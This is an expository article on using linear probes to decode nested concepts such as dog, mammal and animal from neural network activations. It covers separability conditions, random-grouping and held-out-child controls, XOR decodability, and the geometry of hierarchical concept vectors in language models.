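# Decoding Hierarchical Concepts from Neural Network Activations: Linear Probes and Consistency between Parent and Child Concepts

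## Probes, activations and ontologies

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of numerical steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps, and nobody writes in a definition of "dog" or "mammal". Researchers can try to decode a concept such as "dog" to find out whether a trained network separates dogs from other things internally. They record the numbers that the network computes for many inputs, then train a small separate classifier to predict from those numbers alone whether the input shows a dog. Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so predicting "dog" but not "mammal" for the same input would be inconsistent. Decoding hierarchical concepts means predicting several such nested concepts from one network, and checking both whether each prediction is correct and whether the predictions are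 consistent with each other.

### Activations

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. An activation is the vector (the ordered list) of numbers that a network computes for an input at a given layer. These vectors can be very long. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) worked with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. After the first block of layers that they measured, the network represents an image as a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers at each, about 200,000 numbers in all. After the last block, the grid is 7 by 7, with 2,048 numbers at each position. To keep the vectors manageable, they pooled each of the 256 or 2,048 channels over the whole grid, which left one number per channel.

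Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector per token at every layer. In their survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe these vectors as a running total, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its own contribution:

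h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

The vector h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The term a_ℓ comes from the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and m_ℓ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Decoding "dog" from the sentence "The dog barked" therefore requires choosing a token as well as a layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at "The" is useless for this at every layer, because "dog" comes later in the sentence.

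### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. For a single concept the usual form is

s = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w contains one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … . The bias b shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so the score s can serve as an estimated probability that the concept applies. For example, if h = (2, −1) and a dog probe has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe predicts "dog" for this activation and any other with w·h + b above zero. A linear probe can separate activations only with a single flat boundary, where w·h + b is exactly zero. This boundary is a line in two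 dimensions and a hyperplane in two thousand, and w is perpendicular to it.

Training chooses w and b. The researcher collects activations with known labels, y = 1 where the input shows a dog and y = 0 where it does not, and looks for the weights that make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

The example above has a loss of 0.20 if it shows a dog and 1.70 if it shows a cat. In the cat case, the next training step adjusts the weights to lower the score. This method is logistic regression. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers typically use either this or a linear support vector machine, which also has a flat boundary but places it by a different criterion. As Alain and Bengio point out, the training problem is convex, so it has no local minima where the search could get stuck, and an unlucky start cannot explain poor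 performance.

The network stays frozen during probing, so each input needs to pass through it only once, which saves compute. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but could train probes on about 6,000 per second once they had saved the activations to disk.

A probe that reads a vector of thousands of numbers can memorise its training examples, and a sufficiently large model can fit even random labels. Researchers therefore count a concept as linearly decodable only if the probe predicts it well on inputs held back from training. Barez and colleagues also ask for a comparison with a probe trained on random labels. They warn that a probe's success shows that the information is present in the activation, but doesn't prove that the network uses it.

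Alain and Bengio's own probes predicted all classes at once with a softmax, a function that makes the scores of all classes add up to one. This suits a list in which exactly one entry is right, but it cannot work for "dog" and "mammal" together, since both are true of a dog and both should score close to one. Giving every concept its own sigmoid probe, with its own w and b, solves this problem. Flat probes are sigmoid probes trained separately for each concept without using the hierarchy, so nothing in their training links the dog probe to the mammal probe.

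### Ontologies and the hierarchy rule

The link between concepts has to come from an external ontology, which is a set of concepts with stated relations between them. The relation that matters most for decoding is "is a kind of". A parent is a broader concept, a child is a narrower concept directly under it, and a leaf has nothing under it. The running example is a small hierarchy whose root is animal, with the children mammal and bird. Mammal has the children dog and whale, and bird has the children sparrow and penguin. The example includes whale and penguin because neither looks much like its sibling.

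This toy hierarchy is a tree, in which every concept except the root has exactly one parent. Real ontologies often allow more than one. WordNet, a database of English, groups synonyms into sets that each stand for one meaning, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counted more than 90,000 word senses and gave chains such as sugar maple, maple, tree, plant. The "is a kind of" relation is transitive, so a sugar maple is also a plant. Miller wrote that a noun usually has only one parent, but "dog" is an exception. In *Sample usage for wordnet*, a manual page for the programming library NLTK, dog has two parents, canine and domestic animal, and 14 ancestors in all, including carnivore, mammal, vertebrate and animal. Such a structure is a directed acyclic graph, in which every link points from child to parent, a child may have several parents, and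 no chain of links returns to its starting point.

The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what gene products (mostly proteins) do and where in the cell they do it, has the same structure. The term "hexose biosynthetic process", the making of a certain class of sugars, sits under both "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process" because it is a special case of each. The ontology matters indirectly for probing because the methods for repairing contradictory predictions come from protein function prediction, where the concepts to predict are terms in this ontology.

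From "is a kind of" follows the hierarchy rule: whatever belongs to a child also belongs to all its ancestors. The dogs are a subset of the mammals, so the probability that an input shows a dog can never exceed the probability that it shows a mammal. For scores this means

s_child ≤ s_parent

for every link in the graph, and a child with several parents may not score higher than the lowest of them. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same rule to photographs of scenes: where a model marks "school" as present, it must mark "building" as well. A prediction that breaks the rule, such as "dog" without "mammal", is a violation. The rule is weaker than it may look. A score of 0.9 for mammal and 0.1 for dog is fine, since the animal may be a whale. Scores of 0.9 for both dog and whale are fine too, however absurd, because the rule relates children to parents and is silent about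 siblings.

The hierarchy rule does not automatically hold for other relations. WordNet records separately that a brim is part of a hat, a ship is part of a fleet, and a dog is a member of a pack, but a photograph of a dog need not show a pack. The Gene Ontology allows labels to pass from part to whole because it includes "A is part of B" only if every A, wherever it exists, exists as part of a B. A protein located in the inner membrane of a mitochondrion is therefore also located in a mitochondrion. The converse relation, "has part", does not allow this inference, and neither does "regulates", since a protein that regulates the breakdown of sugar need not take part in it. Before imposing the hierarchy rule on a set of probes, a researcher has to check that every link in the ontology supports the inference from child to parent.

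### From leaf labels to training labels

Datasets usually come with one label per example, often a leaf. To train a probe for a parent, the researcher passes each label up the graph: an image labelled "dog" becomes a positive example for dog, mammal and animal. The Gene Ontology works by the same convention. In the Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, a positive label on a term implies a label on all its "is a" and "part of" parents. Negative labels travel the other way, for whatever is not a mammal is not a dog either. Applied to the toy hierarchy, the procedure gives these training labels:

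| Input shows | animal | mammal | bird | dog | whale | sparrow | penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a whale | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a sparrow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Passing labels up the hierarchy gives only the ones. Assigning the zeros also requires assuming that each input shows only one thing and that the leaves are mutually exclusive. An image labeled only "mammal" may or may not show a dog, so using it as a negative example for "dog" would be a mistake.

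The table includes a chair because a probe for the root concept needs examples from outside the hierarchy. With only the four animals, at 100 images each, the dog probe has 100 positive examples and 300 negative ones, and the mammal probe has 200 of each. The animal probe has 400 positives and no negatives, so it could score perfectly by classifying every image as an animal. How hard its task is depends on which outside examples the researcher picks. The labels also depend on the decisions of the ontology's editors. Under WordNet's links, every photograph of a dog is a positive example for "domestic animal", even if the dog is feral.

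### Where the subject came from

By 2015, researchers were training classifiers on the internal vectors of networks, mostly to look for grammatical information in language models. Alain and Bengio called the linear ones probes and gave a clear rationale for using them. They compared probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a probe at the first block misclassified 94% of validation images. The error fell almost steadily from block to block, to 31% at the last.

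Alain and Bengio explained this by arguing that depth changes the form of the information. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did, but it can make the information easier to use. They compared a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the picture. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer. Probe results need caution, though, because even random transformations can make classes easier to separate. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across untrained layers.

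The classes in these experiments formed a flat list and were the same ones the networks had been trained to distinguish. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) introduced an ontology, aiming to justify a network's output in terms that people use. They tested three networks, each of which had learned to recognise one type of train (A, B or C) in simple drawings with about 99% accuracy. They wrote an ontology of trains and wagons, and for each of eleven concepts in it they trained a "mapping network" to predict the concept from the activations, with 800 examples for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some mapping networks were a single neuron with a sigmoid output, which is a linear probe; others had three layers. Accuracy was generally highest for concepts relevant to a network's task. They could not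 extract from any of the networks whether a train had a wagon with an open roof, which was irrelevant to all three tasks.

In the ontology, a train is type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train, and a long freight train is defined as anything that is both a long train and a freight train. Suppose the second network classifies a drawing as type B, and the mapping networks detect "long train" and "freight train" but not "passenger train". A reasoning program can then search for the smallest set of definitions and observations that implies "type B", and that set is the justification. For 85.5% to 94.2% of the test images, depending on the network, every justification the program found was based on correctly extracted concepts.

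De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledged that their justifications are plausible accounts of an output and need not match how the network arrived at it. They also held that linear classifiers are in general too weak to extract the concepts of an ontology. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on this claim, reporting that relations between parents and children were linearly recoverable in four language models and five subject areas. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite noted that errors in the extracted concepts could leave the reasoning program with observations that contradict the ontology. They mentioned one remedy, removing the fewest observations needed to resolve the contradiction, but left it outside the scope of their paper.

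That difficulty does not arise in most probing studies because they train one probe per concept and treat the concepts as independent, as *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes. Nested concepts raise three questions. Can a linear probe decode a parent such as "mammal", or does it only recognize the particular mammals in its training set? Do separately trained probes for dog, mammal and animal give consistent answers for the same photograph? If not, what do we lose by making them consistent?

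## What makes a parent concept linearly separable

Labels pass up the hierarchy, so the positive examples for a parent's probe are all the examples of its children. If the children of "mammal" are "dog" and "whale", the positive examples are the dogs and the whales. Whether a hyperplane can separate them from everything else depends on where the children lie in activation space and what lies between them.

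### The convex-hull criterion

Let P be the finite set of activations of the parent's examples, and Q the finite set of activations of all other examples. The convex hull of a set consists of every weighted average of its points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and that of three points is usually a triangle. A hyperplane can separate P from Q, with all of P strictly on one side and all of Q strictly on the other, exactly when their convex hulls do not intersect.

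If a hyperplane separates P from Q, their hulls cannot meet. The score w·h + b of a weighted average of activations is the weighted average of their scores. So if every activation in P has a positive score and every activation in Q has a negative one, the same is true of every point in their respective hulls, and a point in both hulls would need a score that is both positive and negative. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, some line segment is the shortest connection between them, and the hyperplane perpendicular to this segment at its midpoint has one hull on each side. A linear support vector machine is designed to find this boundary.

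The convex hull of the mammal activations contains the hulls of the dog and whale activations and also every mixture of the two, including mixtures that no photograph would produce. A single sparrow activation among those mixtures rules out a perfect mammal probe, even if it is far from every actual dog and whale activation. The parent is easier in another respect, because a mammal probe doesn't have to tell dogs from whales. If the activations of dogs and wolves overlapped completely, neither child probe would work, but a probe for "canine" could still be perfect. So success at one level of the hierarchy doesn't guarantee success at the level above or below.

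### Good child probes, bad parent probe

The smallest example in which the child concepts are linearly separable but the parent isn't needs one dimension and three leaves. If dogs are at −1, sparrows at 0 and whales at +1, the threshold x < −0.5 picks out the dogs perfectly and x > 0.5 picks out the whales. But the sparrows lie between the two groups of mammals, so no mammal threshold gets more than two of the three leaves right. Logistic regression with equally many examples of each leaf gives w = 0 and a mammal score of 2/3 for every input, including sparrows. Adding the raw scores of the two child probes doesn't help either, because −x − 0.5 and x − 0.5 sum to −1 everywhere.

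An input shows a mammal if either the dog probe or the whale probe responds, so taking the larger of the two scores gives a perfect mammal classifier. But taking the larger score is not a linear operation, so the decoder performs a step that the network has not. Changing the activations would also solve the problem. With the dogs at (−1, 0) and the whales at (1, 0), moving the sparrows off the line to (0, 1) allows a horizontal boundary at height 0.5 to separate the mammals from the sparrows.

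Child readouts do add up to a parent under a stronger condition. Suppose that each leaf has a linear readout f(h) = w·h + b whose value is close to 1 on its own leaf and close to 0 on every other. Then the sum

f_mammal = f_dog + f_whale

is close to 1 on mammals and close to 0 on everything else, and a threshold of 1/2 separates them. The mammal probe's weight vector is the sum of its children's. Small errors accumulate: if each readout stays within ε of its target, the sum of m readouts stays within mε, so the threshold is safe as long as mε < 1/2. A parent with ten children needs readouts accurate to within 0.05. Flat probes offer no such guarantee, because their training rewards them for putting each input far on the correct side of a boundary and not for hitting the values 1 and 0. In the three-leaf example no such readout for whales exists. A linear function that is 0 at −1 and at 0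 is also 0 at +1.

If each leaf's cluster is tight enough to treat as a single point, these readouts exist for all leaves at once exactly when no leaf lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. This requires at least K − 1 dimensions for K leaves. Unfortunately, summing readouts then gives a perfect probe for any set of leaves, including sets like "dog or penguin" that no ontology treats as a parent concept.

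### Why success can come for free

How often does this happen with fewer dimensions? With N leaves there are 2^N ways of declaring each leaf in or out of a parent, counting "all" and "none". Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts how many of these groupings a hyperplane can produce, and notes that several authors had proved the result before him. The points must be in general position, which means no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on as far as the dimension of the space allows. For N points in d dimensions the count is

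S(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n. Cover's own sum stops one term earlier because he first treats hyperplanes through the origin. A free threshold has the same effect as one more dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take N points and add a new one. Every separable grouping of the old points gives at least one separable grouping of the enlarged set, with the new point on whichever side it happens to fall. It gives two if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift of the hyperplane then puts the point on either side. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

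S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1)

and repeated substitution, starting from the two groupings of a single point, leads to the formula. For four and eight leaves it gives these numbers:

| Dimensions | Separable groupings of 4 leaves (out of 16) | Separable groupings of 8 leaves (out of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 58 |
| 3 | 16 | 128 |
| 5 | 16 | 240 |
| 7 | 16 | 256 |

If the four leaves are the corners of a quadrilateral in the plane, the two groupings that are not separable are the pairs of opposite corners. With a third dimension, these are separable too. In general, every grouping is separable when d is at least N − 1, and exactly half are when N = 2(d + 1). Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear threshold unit at two points per adjustable weight. In high dimensions, the fraction of separable groupings falls abruptly from nearly all to almost none as the number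 of points passes this capacity.

Probing is usually done far below capacity. The pooled activations of ResNet-50's last block have 2,048 dimensions. If the thousand ImageNet classes were tight clusters in general position, a linear probe could separate all 2^1000 groupings of them, and half of the groupings would become inseparable only at 4,098 clusters. A perfect probe for mammals would then be no more remarkable than a perfect probe for 200 classes chosen at random.

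A perfect fit also does not determine how the probe will classify new points. Cover called a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that separate the training points can put it on either side. Averaged over all separable groupings, the probability of this is S(N, d−1) / S(N, d), which equals 1 whenever N is no larger than d. So with no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Cover's result is about random groupings. He explicitly left out the "bunching according to category" found in physical data, and real probes predict new inputs well because of that bunching.

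### When the clusters are wide

Real leaves are clouds and not points, and their width changes the picture. Give the four animals of the toy hierarchy these centres in three dimensions:

| Leaf | Class axis | Habitat axis | Mixed axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | −2 | 0.3 |
| whale | 2 | 2 | −0.3 |
| sparrow | −2 | −2 | −0.3 |
| penguin | −2 | 2 | 0.3 |

The first axis separates mammals from birds, and the second separates water animals from land animals. The third separates dogs and penguins from whales and sparrows, which is a meaningless grouping. If we consider only the centres, all 16 groupings are linearly separable, including this one.

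Suppose the individual activations are normally distributed around their centres with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A boundary at zero then misclassifies 2.3% of the examples on the class axis and 38% on the mixed axis. A probe for "dog or penguin" can do better by separating only the dogs and leaving the penguins on the wrong side, but it still gets about 30% wrong. Both groupings were equally separable when the clusters were tight. With wide clusters, accuracy depends on how far apart the two groups are relative to the scatter, so a parent whose children lie close together has an advantage.

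Only accuracy on new inputs shows this advantage. *Probing the Probes* trained logistic regression probes for 148 concepts on ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept and far more dimensions than images. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on held-out images was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The random-grouping control

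A researcher rarely knows how tight the clusters are, or how much of a probe's success the number of dimensions explains. A random-grouping control measures how much of that success an arbitrary grouping would also achieve. It keeps the leaves, the examples and the training method, but replaces the parent with a random set of equally many leaves, trains the same probe on it, and tests on held-out examples. The difference between the accuracy for the real parent and the average over many random groupings is the part of the success that is specific to the real parent. The toy hierarchy is too small for this control, because one of the two other ways of pairing its leaves is "lives in water", which is also a meaningful concept. With a parent that has 10 of 100 leaves, there are about 17 trillion possible groupings of the same size, and almost all of them are meaningless.

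The idea comes from language research. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech has found grammar in the activations or has merely learned the task itself. For comparison they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that a given word had the same meaningless tag wherever it occurred. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, which kept the balance of the labels similar. On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model of 2018, the results were:

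| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The more complex probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its advantage on the real task may well come from its greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

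Assigning a random label to each leaf, like assigning a random tag to each word, is a much tougher control than assigning one to each example. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports the easier kind, with labels shuffled between whole sequences. On parity tracking, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. This rules out a probe that can score well on new sequences with arbitrary labels, but not a mammal probe that recognises dogs and whales separately, because shuffling the labels of individual images breaks the labels' link to the leaves as well as to the parent.

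The choice of what to shuffle also matters in other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the chain than from late ones, so a probe could score well using only the position. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The first control corresponds to grouping leaves at random.

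*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind the whole approach, that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task and any success must therefore come from the probe. Its method, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The objection is plainly right for hierarchies, because an activation from which one can read "dog" and "penguin" contains everything needed for "dog or penguin". But this only changes how one should interpret the control. A high score on random groupings does not prove that the probe is too powerful, since knowledge of the leaves may be enough to explain the parent's score, which is what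 the researcher wanted to find out.

The control is also useless when clusters are so tight that random groupings reach 100% accuracy, because no real parent can beat them, even if the mammals lie close together. Researchers then have to make the task harder. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by training on fewer examples, by penalising large weights, and by restricting the probe to ten dimensions, which raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. A probe for a single parent already uses only one direction, but a researcher can still compress the activations to fewer dimensions than there are leaves. According to Cover's count, some random groupings will then no longer be linearly separable.

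### The held-out-child test

The held-out-child test shows more directly whether a probe has learned "mammal" or only the particular mammals in its training set. The researcher trains the parent probe on some of the child concepts and tests it on another. The test set also needs negative examples, preferably of a new kind, because a probe that labels everything "mammal" would classify every whale correctly. For a fair test in the toy hierarchy, the researcher could train the probe to separate dogs from sparrows, then test it on whales and penguins.

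The coordinates above show what the outcome depends on. Let the centres lie at distance a from zero on the class axis and at distance c on the mixed axis. A probe that puts its boundary halfway between the dogs and the sparrows has a weight vector proportional to (a, 0, c). Its scores for the centres are then

dog: a² + c²
whale: a² − c²

and the sparrow and penguin scores are −(a² + c²) and −(a² − c²). The probe classifies whales and penguins correctly if a is larger than c, so the class axis has to be longer than the mixed one. With a = 2 and c = 0.3 the scores are 4.09 for dogs and 3.91 for whales, and the test is an easy success. Now suppose the researcher had wanted "dog or penguin" instead. The same training data, dogs against sparrows, produce the same probe, and it gets both new leaves wrong. A random grouping gives a probe nothing to extrapolate from, so success on this test is far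 harder to come by for free.

Neuroscientists use the same design. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measure cross-condition generalisation performance, which is a decoder's accuracy on task conditions absent from its training. The usual procedure instead trains on some samples from every condition and tests on other samples from the same conditions. They found variables that generalised in this way, and many others that a linear classifier could also decode, both in the brain areas they studied and in simulated networks. Both properties can hold at once, as in the toy example, where the class axis is long and the mixed axis is short but not zero.

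*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) examines a close parallel in vision models. It tests whether the step from "two" to "three" has the same direction in activation space for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. The study covers ten such changes, including clean to dirty and young to old, in 46 models. Within one kind of image, the researchers matched each "two" with a similar "three", averaged the differences, and checked whether a held-out difference pointed the same way more than expected by chance. It did in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. Between different kinds of image, the direction carried over in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. This rate varied widely between changes. It was 99.3% for dog to horse, where the kinds of image were styles such as photographs and sketches, but 18.3% for dry to wet.

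These tests were fairly lenient. For one of the CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, the step from two to three carried over between all four kinds of image, even though the average cosine between the direction for dots and the differences among handwritten digits was just 0.17 (identical directions would give 1). When Sonthalia and colleagues used the directions as probes on a new kind of image, they first recentred its activations using five labelled images per class, which a strict held-out-child test would not allow. Still, models with stronger directions within each kind of image also tended to share them between kinds, which suggests that vision models need not always have this problem.

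Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result that suggests what a network needs for a probe to pass such tests regardless of which children it trained on. The result covers concepts that have two values each and combine freely, such as class and habitat. They require that linear readouts trained on some combinations classify all the others correctly, and that retraining on a different permitted selection leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. With standard training, this is possible only if each activation is a sum of one component per concept, and the components of different concepts vary at right angles. In the toy example, training on dogs and sparrows gives the probe weights (a, 0, c), whereas training on whales and penguins gives (a, 0, −c), so the two probes agree everywhere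 only if c = 0. The theorem doesn't fit a hierarchy perfectly, because "dog" can't combine with "bird". Uselis and colleagues found the predicted structure only in part in existing models, and models with more of it tended to generalise better.

The result of a held-out-child test depends heavily on which child is held out. A mammal probe trained on dogs and cats will probably recognise wolves but may well fail on whales, perhaps because the network represents whales in a different part of activation space, or perhaps because the probe learned to detect fur. Success is also ambiguous if the new child shares an incidental feature with the old ones. A sensible precaution is to hold out each child in turn and report the worst result as well as the average.

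### XORs of arbitrary features

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has argued that language models are full of axes like the mixed one in the toy example, which may look contrived. He claims that whenever two features are linearly decodable from a language model, so is their XOR, even if the model has no conceivable use for it. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true. For example, "dog or penguin" is the XOR of "mammal" and "lives in water", because dogs have only the first property, penguins only the second, whales both and sparrows neither. Marks had set out to refute a similar suggestion by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, but ended up agreeing with it.

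His evidence came from Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and began half of them with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". He recorded the activation after layer 14 at the final full stop and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. Probes for XORs of the features, such as "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not", were perfect or nearly perfect on the remaining 20%. Other arbitrary pairs of features gave the same result. When he scrambled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than 75%. A linear probe can reach that score by computing OR, which agrees with XOR in three cases out of four.

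Marks was uneasy about his conclusion because it seemed to imply that linear probes should do worse on new kinds of input than they often do. Suppose a probe learns "mammal" from land animals only. "Mammal" and "dog or penguin" have identical labels on those examples, so the training data cannot separate them, and the probe will use both axes. If the two axes were equally long (a = c in the toy example), whales and penguins would lie on the boundary and the probe could only guess. Yet in Marks's own data, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, although one trained on plain statements transferred badly to negated ones. His best guess was that basic features vary more strongly than their XORs. The leading directions of variation in his data supported this, with "not" dominating the first and "Alice" the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the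 sixth onwards. He did not know why basic features would vary more strongly.

Shah replied that it was not so puzzling, because a network devotes more of its resources to features that help its predictions, and accidental XORs should grow weaker as they combine more features. Another respondent suggested that if a network computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present, that systematic difference is enough for a probe to detect the XOR. Fabien Roger simulated random networks and found that XORs became decodable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. One attempt to repeat the finding on a different model, with product reviews, reached over 90% for the separate features but at most 75% for the XOR.

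An older case also seems to count against the strong form of the claim. Researchers studying a network trained on the game Othello could not at first use linear probes to decode whether a square held a black or a white piece. Neel Nanda later succeeded by probing for "mine" and "theirs" instead. "Black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white to move".

The strongest form of the claim is therefore doubtful, but there is good evidence for the weaker claim that some meaningless combinations can be decoded from real language models. This is enough to justify the random-grouping control. It also explains how a parent probe can pass every test on familiar child concepts and still rely partly on a direction that pushes a new child concept toward the wrong class.

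### Decodable, represented, used

The claim "The network knows what a mammal is" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. The weakest is that "mammal" is linearly decodable. Cover's count shows that this can follow from the separability of the leaves alone, and the random-grouping control measures the extent to which it does.

A stronger claim is that the network represents "mammal" with its own direction, which the children share, and not just with a sum of separate readouts for dogs and whales. The held-out-child test provides some evidence about this claim but cannot settle it, because the shared direction may represent something that merely accompanies mammals. *Probing the Probes* shows how serious this problem is. For each concept, it collected images that an ordinary probe had wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe classified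 as horses. It then trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples, so the second horse probe was trained without any images of horses. On the real task, the second probes still averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Evidently, the ordinary probes had relied heavily on features that tend to appear alongside the concepts.

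The strongest claim is that the network uses the direction to produce its output. Barez and colleagues warn that probe accuracy cannot establish this, because a probe only reads the activations without changing them. A researcher has to intervene, for example by deleting the mammal direction from the activations and checking whether the network still treats whales as mammals. If its behaviour changes in the expected way, and deleting a random direction has no such effect, that is good evidence of use. If nothing changes, the result is much harder to interpret, because the activations may contain the same information along other directions and the network may be using those. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Before concluding that the network does not need "mammal", the researcher should train a fresh probe on the altered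 activations to see whether it can still identify mammals.

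## The geometry of parent and child vectors

A held-out-child test can suggest that dogs and whales share one "mammal" direction in a network, but it doesn't show how that direction relates to the directions for "dog" and "animal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives this relationship for the final step of a language model, where the network turns its last activation into a prediction of the next word. Under the paper's assumptions, a child's vector is the parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it.

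### From activations to words

A language model stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. Gemma-2B, the model in the main experiments, has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. To continue a text x, the model takes the last layer's activation at the last token, λ(x), and computes its dot product with every unembedding vector. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities:

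P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [P(cat | x) / P(dog | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(cat) − γ(dog))

Adding a vector v to the activation therefore shifts these log-odds by v·(γ(cat) − γ(dog)), whatever the text was.

The model's behaviour does not determine the angles between its vectors. Multiplying all unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix, and all activations by the transpose of its inverse, leaves every probability unchanged but can change the angles. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling their first coordinates gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3. A claim that two vectors are perpendicular therefore needs a reason for choosing one coordinate system over others.

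Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely have perpendicular directions. The sex of a person and the language of the text are such a pair, because a model can write "king" or "queen" in English or in French. They call these concepts causally separable, and they call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product. To estimate it, they whiten the unembedding vectors:

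g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Whitening subtracts the average unembedding vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary's unembedding vectors have equal variance in every direction. It uses no information about which concepts can vary freely, so treating the result as the causal inner product is an assumption. If the assumption holds, activations and unembedding vectors share one space, and the direction that moves an activation from one concept to another is also the direction in which the unembedding vectors of the words for those concepts differ.

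### What counts as an animal vector

They define a vector as representing "animal" if adding any positive multiple of it to any activation makes an animal word more likely to come next, without changing the probabilities of two other kinds of concept. The first kind is causally separable from "animal", such as the language of the text. The second is subordinate to "animal", such as the choice between "dog" and "cat" given that the next word is an animal. Without the condition on subordinate concepts, a vector that also shifted the odds from birds to mammals could count as an animal vector, even though it mixes "animal" and "mammal".

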